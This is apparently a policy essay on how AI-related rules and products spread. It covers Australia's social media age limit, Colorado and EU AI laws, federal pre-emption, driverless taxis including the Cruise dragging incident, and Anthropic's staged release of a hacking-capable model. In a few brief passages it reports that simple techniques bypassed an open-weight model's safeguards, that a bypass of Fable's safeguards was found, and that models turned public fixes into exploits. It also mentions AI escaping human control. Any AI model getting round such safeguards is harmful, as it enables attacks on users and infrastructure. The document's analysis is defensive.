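At least ten other governments were moving towards similar laws before the official evaluation's first results came out on 31 July 2026. In June, Britain announced a ban for under-16s. France's National Assembly had passed a limit of 15, with provisions for parental consent. Barnes and colleagues report that Slovenia, Poland, Spain, Denmark and Malaysia were considering similar proposals, and Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) adds Greece, Norway and Türkiye. None of them could yet know whether the law had made Australian children healthier or happier.

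Some evidence on enforcement was already available. In March, the Australian regulator had reported that, according to parents, about seven in ten children with accounts on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok had kept them. Britain's technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that Britain will go further than Australia, according to GMX. Platforms in Britain will need "highly effective" age checks, while Australia requires only reasonable steps.

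If Britain does this, it will copy Australia's limit and strengthen the part that failed. Prussia and France did worse, copying Britain's factory laws without the inspectors. But the wording alone doesn't prove that Britain learned this from Australia, because British law already required pornography sites to use "highly effective" age checks.

Amrit Kaur Purba, whose commentary on the Australian study is quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia’s Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*, thinks this lesson about implementation may prove as important as any headline result. The lesson was available within months, while evidence about children's mental health will take years. A government that waits for that evidence leaves more children exposed to whatever harm social media does, which is a reason to act early if the harm is real and a ban reduces it.

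Governments may also have been learning whether the age limit was popular. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) points out that lawmakers can copy a policy because it succeeded politically, whether or not it achieved its purpose. About 68 percent of Australian parents supported the age limit both before it took effect and three months later. A minister abroad could reasonably conclude that a ban was popular even when it worked badly.

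Each country that copies the Australian law makes the law harder to evaluate. Suppose Australian teenagers are less depressed in 2028 than in 2025. If British teenagers have no ban and are just as depressed as before, the law may have caused the improvement. But researchers lose that comparison if Britain has had the same ban for a year, much as they ran out of colleges without Facebook.

Researchers can learn more when countries adopt different rules than when they copy one another. If France sets its minimum age for social media at 15 and Britain at 16, researchers can compare 15-year-olds in the two countries. Singapore is considering daily time limits for teenagers, which would test whether using social media less is enough without a ban.

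### Do governments copy what works?

In 1932 US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could act as a laboratory and try a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. The other states benefit only if they learn from how the experiment turns out.

Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, tested whether they do, using the Children's Health Insurance Program. Congress created the programme in 1997, and each state designs its own scheme to insure children from poorer families. Volden looked at pairs of states in each year from 1998 to 2001 and asked whether the first state had changed its scheme to be more like the second's. Fifty states make 2,450 such pairs, since Ohio copying Texas counts separately from Texas copying Ohio.

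Volden found that states were more likely to copy other states' successful schemes than failing ones, so they weren't merely following fashion. Evidence of success counted most for changes that cut the programme's costs and for changes made by legislatures instead of government agencies.

This is encouraging for AI, because no state had a long head start with children's insurance either. All the states set up their schemes within a few years, yet they could still learn from one another because the schemes differed. But insurance is also an easy case, because a state can count its insured children every year, and covering a child in Ohio doesn't affect a child in Texas. The effects of an AI law are harder to measure and may spread beyond the state.

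Competition between states can also spread policies, or stop them from spreading, regardless of how well they work. States adopted lotteries partly because their residents were buying tickets in neighbouring states. They may avoid strict labour or environmental laws for fear that employers will leave, and an AI company's threat to move could similarly deter them from passing strict AI laws.

### Colorado's experiment never began

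In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or strongly influence important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. The law required companies that built or used these systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. It also required risk-management programmes and yearly assessments of the systems' impact.

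The governor, Jared Polis, signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on changes in 2025, so they postponed it to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law as unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case. A federal court suspended enforcement in April, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement before the original law had taken effect.

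The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. It still requires record-keeping and telling people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that the new law also divides liability by fault, whereas under the old one a developer and a user of AI could each be liable for all of the damage.

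The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but it may also start late. LawFuel reports that the court's suspension covers the new law too, and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a request from xAI. xAI will file that request only after Colorado finishes its detailed rules.

Colorado rewrote its law without any results from the original version. The legislators may well have been right that the original was too broad, but they based that conclusion on objections from companies and officials. Nobody found out how much an annual assessment costs a small employer or whether it prevents any discrimination. Another state considering the same idea can learn from Colorado how strong the opposition will be, but almost nothing about whether the rules would have worked.

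### Should one federal rule replace the states' laws?

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on many subjects. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill to do this for AI. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that outside auditors would examine the leading companies twice a year.

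*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating a different draft in September. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

The argument for a federal rule is strongest when the rule covers the models themselves. A company trains one model and sells it in every state, so fifty sets of rules on training could conflict, and the strictest state would in effect decide for everyone. A large company can more easily pay lawyers to deal with these conflicts than a start-up can. The federal government also has better access to the intelligence and technical staff needed to judge whether a model is dangerous.

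Opponents worry about what people would lose while state laws are barred. House Democrats rejected the Obernolte–Trahan draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress bars state laws and the federal ones turn out to be weak, no state can try anything better for three years. That is a long time in AI, roughly the period from ChatGPT's launch to Australia's age limit.

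How much researchers can learn about AI rules depends heavily on which state laws Congress overrides. A Colorado rule on how banks use AI to approve loans applies only to loans in Colorado, so researchers can compare them with loans in Utah. They can't make that comparison for a California rule on how companies train models, because it also changes the models people in Utah get. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly have this problem, since they target the safety practices of the largest developers. Researchers can still learn from such laws whether companies are able to comply and whether their safety reports contain anything useful. But they would lose less evidence if Congress barred only state laws on model development than if it also barred laws on how banks, employers and hospitals use AI.

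### Europe's trial starts late

The largest separate trial of AI rules is the European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its requirements for high-risk systems resemble Colorado's original law, and those for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, five weeks after Colorado's. On 27 July, six days before that deadline, an amendment postponed the high-risk rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the changes, which leave the two places' experiments as follows:

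| Law | Planned start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 law | February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado's 2026 law | 1 January 2027 | Enforcement suspended as of June |
| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| EU rules for high-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

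The EU delayed its rules because the technical standards weren't ready, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Companies were supposed to use those standards to work out what the law required. If the EU had enforced the rules anyway, companies would have had to guess how to comply, and the results would have reflected those guesses. But the delay means that anyone who hoped to see the rules tried before copying them will have to wait. Australia took almost eight months from the start of its law to publish even early results. At that pace, the first findings on Europe's stand-alone systems would arrive in the summer of 2028.

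Other parts of the Act have gone ahead. ComplexDiscovery noted in June that the general start date was still 2 August 2026, and that the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, would get its full enforcement powers the same day. From December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that create nude images of real people without their consent. Companies have until the same month to make AI-generated content identifiable, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

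All 27 EU countries get these rules at the same time, so researchers can't compare member countries that have them with member countries that don't. They will have to compare Europe with places that differ from it in many other ways. Some national authorities may enforce the rules more strictly than others, which would allow some comparison, but the countries with stricter enforcement may also have had more careful companies to begin with.

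### Rules that cross borders, and rules that come after the harm

Companies can erase the difference between places by applying one government's rule more widely, as OpenAI did with its privacy form after Italy's ban. People elsewhere benefit if the rule is good, but researchers can no longer find out whether it is, because they have no one without the rule to compare against.

Companies are most likely to apply a stricter rule everywhere when running two versions costs more than giving everyone the stricter one. This is true of safety tests before a model's release, because the company has to test the model only once. Age checks are easier to limit to one country, because a platform usually knows roughly where a user is. Even so, the eSafety Commissioner's *Key developments show eSafety’s holistic approach is working* links Australia's law to new age checks that Google plans for its app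 store. If Google uses them in other countries too, children there will be a less useful comparison group for testing the effects of Australia's law.

A rule introduced after a technology has spread also comes too late to prevent the first harm. Half of Australian children aged 10 to 15 had an account when the law took effect, and any damage to their sleep or mental health had already been done. Taking accounts away from them is harder than keeping a new product off the market, as the United States did with thalidomide. The Australian regulator has to get companies to identify millions of existing users, who may not want to be identified.

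The law may therefore work best for children who were too young to have accounts in 2025. The official evaluation will measure little of this, because a child who was ten when the law began will be twelve at the last planned survey, still a year below the previous minimum age on most of these platforms.

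## Driverless taxis: AI that still arrives city by city

Driverless taxis have spread much more slowly than chatbots. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026 it had reached 14 American cities and none abroad (Holt 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*). Londoners could use ChatGPT on the same day as people in Phoenix, but they still can't hail a driverless taxi six years after Waymo's launch, which is about as long as the average country waited for the internet.

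Engineers classify Waymo's cars as Level 4, which means they do all the driving without human supervision, but only under set conditions, such as within a certain area or in certain weather.

### Why a launch takes months in each city

Waymo's 2026 launch in San Diego followed the usual steps. In July Waymo announced that it would remove the human supervisors from its cars there (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). In August it got permission to carry passengers (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*). In September it began admitting people who had signed up, and on 14 October it opened to anyone with the app (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Two weeks later it was expanding its service area.

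Local roads slow a launch too. Waymo's work in Tokyo began with a plan for people to drive its cars to collect data, according to an April 2025 Reuters report cited in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). Differences in weather can also make experience in one city less useful in another. Waymo notes that the cities in its published safety data get no appreciable snow. It opened to the public in Denver, where it does snow, only in September and is now heading into its first winter of public service there.

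Each city also needs cars with expensive sensors, depots to charge them, and someone to insure them. When a car has no driver, injured people will usually claim against the company behind it, and an insurer has to set a price using crashes from other cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) is about this pricing problem.

### Where the taxis run

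Waymo's main rival abroad is Apollo Go, which belongs to the Chinese internet company Baidu. It began charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. By November 2025 it was expanding a fully driverless fleet in Abu Dhabi with a local partner, AutoGo, Gasgoo reported. These are some of the main launches:

| Place | Company | Start of service |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Waymo | 2020 |
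| San Francisco | Waymo | 2022 |
| Wuhan and Chongqing | Apollo Go | 2022 |
| Los Angeles | Waymo | 2023 |
| Austin | Waymo | 2024, on a limited scale |
| Abu Dhabi | Apollo Go | Driverless by November 2025 |
| Denver, San Diego and Tampa | Waymo | September 2026 |
| London | Wayve and Uber | September 2026, with a human at the wheel |

Driverless taxis are spreading faster. Waymo took four years to reach its first four cities, then opened three more on a single day in September 2026. In late October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week, in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A city that expects years of warning may therefore get much less than London has had.

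### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Then it began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles an hour.

Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was designed to pull over rather than make an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed by keeping the car from recognising that it was already in the outermost lane. Cruise published these findings with a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, but nobody mentioned it at those meetings.

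Cruise and the state disagree about what the officials saw. According to the suspension order from California DMV (2023), the state's motor vehicle department, the video they were shown ended when the car first stopped. The department learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had played or tried to play the whole video, that bad internet connections had probably disrupted playback in three meetings, and that the evidence did not show intent to deceive. But Cruise was paying for the review, and Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, pointed out that the review was unfinished and that some employees had been unavailable for interview.

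Cruise's later admission makes the kinder account harder to believe. It had also left the dragging out of its written report to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, and did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of filing a false record to influence the investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. It agreed to pay $500,000 and report on its compliance for three years.

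California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash. It said that the cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was hurt, and that the company's silence had kept regulators from judging the risk properly. Cruise then halted its cars across the country and recalled its software. Other cities benefited from California's decision without having to run their own investigations. Cruise lost so much public trust over the collision that its driverless programme eventually closed.

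National rules changed less. NHTSA already required crash reports, which is why prosecutors could charge Cruise with falsifying one. In June 2025 the agency stopped requiring companies to report many of the most minor collisions. It still doesn't require them to report how many miles their cars drive, so researchers can't work out most companies' crash rates.

### How safe are Waymo's cars?

One terrible crash is little evidence of how often driverless taxis crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides the strongest independent evidence. American car insurers fund the institute and have an interest in knowing the true risk, though the study had to rely on Waymo's own figure for the miles its cars had driven.

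Counting crashes fairly was the hard part. Until 2025 companies had to report even a scrape in a car park entrance, while people fail to report around half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no driver. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without one, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06:

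**1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.32, or 68 percent fewer crashes per mile**

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that people would report | 64 | 68% fewer | 60% to 75% fewer |
| Someone injured | 14 | 81% fewer | 68% to 89% fewer |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 2 | 91% fewer | 63% to 98% fewer |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 76% fewer | 97% fewer to 69% more |
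| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 19% more | 62% fewer to 269% more |

The first three results are solid. We can't conclude much from the figures for pedestrians, cyclists and deaths because they are based on too few crashes. Human drivers in these areas were involved in one fatal crash for roughly every 45 million miles, so going 50 million miles without one could easily be luck.

Waymo's own newer figures cover 271 million miles to June 2026. They show about 3 crashes with serious injuries where human drivers would have had 58, a reduction of 95 percent. The company says it still hasn't driven far enough for a reliable result on deaths.

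In San Francisco, IIHS finds that Waymo had 76 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while Waymo says 90 percent. The results differ mainly because IIHS puts the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo adds an estimate of the crashes that people don't report, but this raises the rate by only about half. Most of the gap between the human rates probably comes from geography. IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets where its taxis do most of their driving. Waymo's choice seems fairer for judging its cars.

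Another reason for caution is that deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. Almost half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes also had nobody inside to be injured, although Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which happen in empty cars too, show a similar reduction. Robotaxis could also add traffic, but on the IIHS injury figures they would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injuries went up.

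Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects to comparing robotaxis with the average human driver, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average doesn't make a car "safe", but they think it is still a legitimate benchmark. It is the right one for estimating what happens if robotaxis replace ordinary driving.

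None of this is evidence about other companies. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, says Apollo Go's safety record is about ten times better than that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Waymo makes a similar claim about its own cars, but companies report their data in different ways and there is no common standard, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

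### Has London learned from San Francisco?

Britain had time to write its law before the cars came. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter test than the American studies used, so a British regulator can't approve Waymo on the 68 percent figure alone.

The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had recommended such offences in January 2022, before the Cruise collision. By the time Parliament passed them, it also had Cruise as an example.

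American safety results don't seem to have set Britain's timetable either. In June 2025 the government brought forward its pilots of commercial services by a year, though most of the Act is due to take effect from late 2027, according to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme* (2026). The IIHS study came out more than a year after that decision. Smaller studies already existed, including one of 7.1 million Waymo miles that found 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. But when the minister responsible, Lightwood, announced the permit rules in April 2026, he presented them as a step towards economic growth as well as safe deployment (*Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026).

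Companies have been able to apply for driverless permits since the spring, but the first London service, from Uber and the British company Wayve, didn't use one. In *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Popa (2026) explains that its cars run under an ordinary private hire licence, which legally requires a human driver. In *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) blames infighting at the city's transport authority, technical trouble and a power struggle at City Hall. So at least part of London's extra delay wasn't caused by officials waiting for evidence.

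Some of London's politicians are asking questions that American experience could answer. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers what the city should require before it consents to a service. Besides road danger, it covers congestion, disabled passengers, the emergency services and taxi drivers' jobs. Crashes per mile don't measure most of these. Researchers could compare changes in traffic and taxi drivers' earnings between cities with and without Waymo, while there are still enough cities without it.

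### What other AI has in common with a taxi

AI that needs a physical presence or a local licence is likely to spread in a similar way. A delivery robot needs pavements it can use, and a diagnostic device usually needs a medical regulator's approval before hospitals can buy it. A chatbot needs neither, even when people ask it medical questions.

Governments could still borrow the reporting rules by requiring chatbot companies to report serious incidents and the number of conversations they handle, so that researchers could calculate a rate. Finding a human benchmark would be harder. Police have recorded car crashes for decades, but nobody has kept a comparable record of the bad advice people got from friends or search engines before chatbots existed.

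Driverless taxis arrive gradually, but a company with cars in 14 cities can send them all the same new software, and a fault in it could appear in every city at once. Waymo's safety figures combine many versions of its software, so they are weaker evidence about the latest one. Cruise could halt its whole fleet and correct its software because it controlled every car, but the maker of an open-weight model can't do that with copies people have already downloaded.

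## Claude Mythos Preview: releasing a model to some users first

Driverless taxis spread slowly because each city needs its own cars and depots. Chatbots have no comparable constraint, so the company behind one has to create a delay if people are to have time to adapt. One way is staged release, which means deliberately giving a product to some users or places before others. In April 2026 Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and building attacks that exploit them. Anthropic first gave it to about 50 organisations responsible for important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had anything similar.

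A government that got cars late could watch their effects abroad and then decide how to respond. Anthropic's partners used the model to remove weaknesses an attacker would need, rather than waiting to see what attackers would do with it. A release like this mainly provides one of the benefits of a slow spread, time to prepare.

### Why restriction works only for a while

Helen Toner first made her argument about adaptation buffers, the periods between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, in reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They had proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding the files of powerful models and building in safeguards. Toner agrees that terrorists could do great harm with advanced AI, but she expects the policy to fail because matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper over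 time, even though training the best model gets more expensive every year. A capability that at first needs a world-class computing centre can often run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later.

A government that wants to stop a particular ability from spreading therefore has to control more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which bomb-makers need less uranium each year, until anyone with a large garden has enough in the soil to warrant an inspection. Controlling only the most advanced models is more realistic, because few organisations can afford to train them, but it doesn't stop the dangerous abilities of last year's models from spreading.

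The figures support Toner on costs. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. The cost of running models has fallen quickly too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two models on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. At list prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while a Chinese open-weight model released five months later cost 28 cents, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

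Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies and governments can delay wide access to a capability, for example by keeping the newest models private for a while. They can also get better at predicting dangerous capabilities, so that defenders know clearly what is coming and can start preparing earlier.

Toner doubts that this would be enough if AI advanced very fast, because governments might face several new kinds of attack within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Someone might also find a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. The argument covers only people misusing AI, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

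### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues sort what a society can do with the time into three kinds, according to the stage an attack has reached. If the target is a hospital's computers, avoidance makes people less likely to attempt an attack, for instance because countries have agreed to prosecute one another's hackers. Defence makes the attempt fail, perhaps because the hospital has already repaired the flaw the attacker tries to use. Remedy limits the damage after a successful attack, through spare systems, plans for rapid repair and compensation.

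In this scheme, staged release is a way to control how AI spreads, and it protects people only if someone uses the time it provides. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, used that time almost entirely for defence. Other measures don't require a new model. A hospital can keep a spare system and practise working without its computers even if it has never heard of Mythos, though a warning about what is coming would give it more reason to hurry.

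### Who got the model, and where

Anthropic named eleven launch partners, all based in the United States: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and could use the model on open-source code as well as their own systems.

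In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members from over 15 countries, which it did not name. The new members included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards block or limit help with risky work such as hacking. Vetted organisations got Mythos 5, a modest improvement on the preview. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The head start for some users has become a lasting difference in what the public and vetted users can do.

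Three days after Fable's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it believed officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only minor flaws that were already known.

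| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) |
| 2 June | About 150 more, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) and vetted partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Nobody, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Late June | A set of US organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5) |

Around 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure reportedly got Mythos 5 back first (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). For a few days access depended on nationality, though a water company in Canada had the same reasons to want the model as one in Ohio. OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

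### What the partners found and repaired

By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or about 200 each on average. In its announcement, Anthropic gave no figure for how many they had fixed. It said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to confirming them, telling whoever maintains the software, and writing and distributing repairs.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an assessment by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, provides indirect evidence that flaws were being repaired. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above in May. Companies usually publish a flaw once they have a fix, so many of these had probably been repaired, at least in the latest version of the software.

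Epoch AI also estimated how big an advance the model was by combining about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. A defender who extended that trend would have expected a model this capable in about November, so Toner's second method, better forecasting, looks difficult.

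The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as an elite security researcher. But in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the jump in reported flaws could have come from more searching rather than from a model that was better at finding them.

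Anthropic could have settled this by giving some of the qualified organisations, chosen at random, an older model and the same credits. Some critical software would have been less thoroughly checked for a few weeks, but every organisation outside the programme would have learned whether it needed Mythos or could start at once with the models it had. If Epoch AI is right that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, much of the work could have begun before April, and the obstacle was a lack of money and attention.

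### How long the head start lasted

The public got Fable 5 only 63 days after the first partners got Mythos Preview. But Fable's safeguards were meant to keep the hacking ability from spreading with it, so the partners' head start is better measured to the day anyone could download an open-weight model of similar ability. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer can't take back the copies.

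By one account, that day came in August, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its assessment warrants a second opinion. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

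The evidence is firmer for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose files became public on 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the institute's hardest one. Since Mythos 5 was slightly better than the preview, Kimi had presumably caught up with the preview too. That gives a range for the head start:

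**shortest: 7 April to August = 4 to 5 months**

**longest: 7 April to 4 November = 211 days, or about 7 months**

The organisations that joined in June had a head start of at most 155 days. Even the first partners' head start was far shorter than the decades people had to adapt to cars. But it was about three times as long as Europeans' wait for Claude 3 Opus on the web, and this time people were using the delay to reduce a specific danger.

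Moonshot might have ended it sooner. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the files. This is Toner's first method, applied by a company that was catching up. The reduction was evidently too small to keep the model below the level of Mythos 5 on AISI's tests.

### Is the gap shrinking?

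Other estimates help to judge whether seven months was typical. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index of general ability to find the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's files came out, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model appearing. The 64 days matter more to a defender, because that is how long this level of ability was available only in closed models.

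Epoch AI has made similar comparisons of general ability, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, while AISI and Barry measured hacking ability:

| Estimate | Ability | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| AISI, models of January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
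| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The general gap shows no steady trend and varies a lot from model to model. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. The gap in hacking narrowed in AISI's tests between 2025 and mid-2026, and the institute's December results suggest that it has stayed about the same since.

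Raschka's method also leaves out any time a model spends in private use. He points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Staged release adds this kind of time. Fable 5 became public on 9 June, two months after the first Glasswing partners began using a model of its class.

Anthropic predicted in early June that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. On its own later account, Z.ai took less than three months. The prediction may still prove right, since it was about many companies. But attackers need only one such model, and an organisation that had planned for December would have been unprepared in August.

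### The time it takes to install a repair

A repair protects people only after they install it, and most of the world's computers belong to people who were never in Project Glasswing. Suppose a partner takes two months to find and fix a flaw, and a hospital installs updates every three months. The hospital will be protected from that flaw within five months of the partner getting the model. That is soon enough if the head start lasts seven months, but possibly too late if it lasts four. If the partner joined in June, the hospital might not have been protected until early November, about when Kimi's files came out. Machines whose manufacturers no longer issue updates never get the repair.

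Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry tested this on Firefox, which has about 200 million users, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026). Mozilla publishes changes to the browser's code before the update containing them reaches users. The AI model GLM-5.3 turned such changes into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

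Their result means that an organisation that installs an update a month late is now at risk from many more people. Before attackers had capable models, only a few were skilled enough to work backwards from a repair to the flaw it fixed. The thousands of repairs from Glasswing make users safer if they update promptly, but users who update late could end up worse off than if nobody had found the flaws. Software makers can help by shortening the time between publishing a change and delivering it, which doesn't require restricting AI.

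It is too early to say whether the head start was long enough. In October so many critical flaws became public, some in widely used software, that people began to speak of "Black October". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats this as when the risks from AI began to materialise. He also notes reports that security teams were overstretched, and takes the extra work as a sign that the system was working. Disclosures can rise because attackers are succeeding or because defenders are finding flaws first, and both probably happened in October.

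### Should a company choose who is protected?

Anthropic alone decided which organisations would get the first chance to repair their software. Some were also potential customers, and organisations that weren't invited had no public body to appeal to. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes the original programme as limited to a few major technology companies. These companies already had some of the best security teams in the world. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies remain badly defended.

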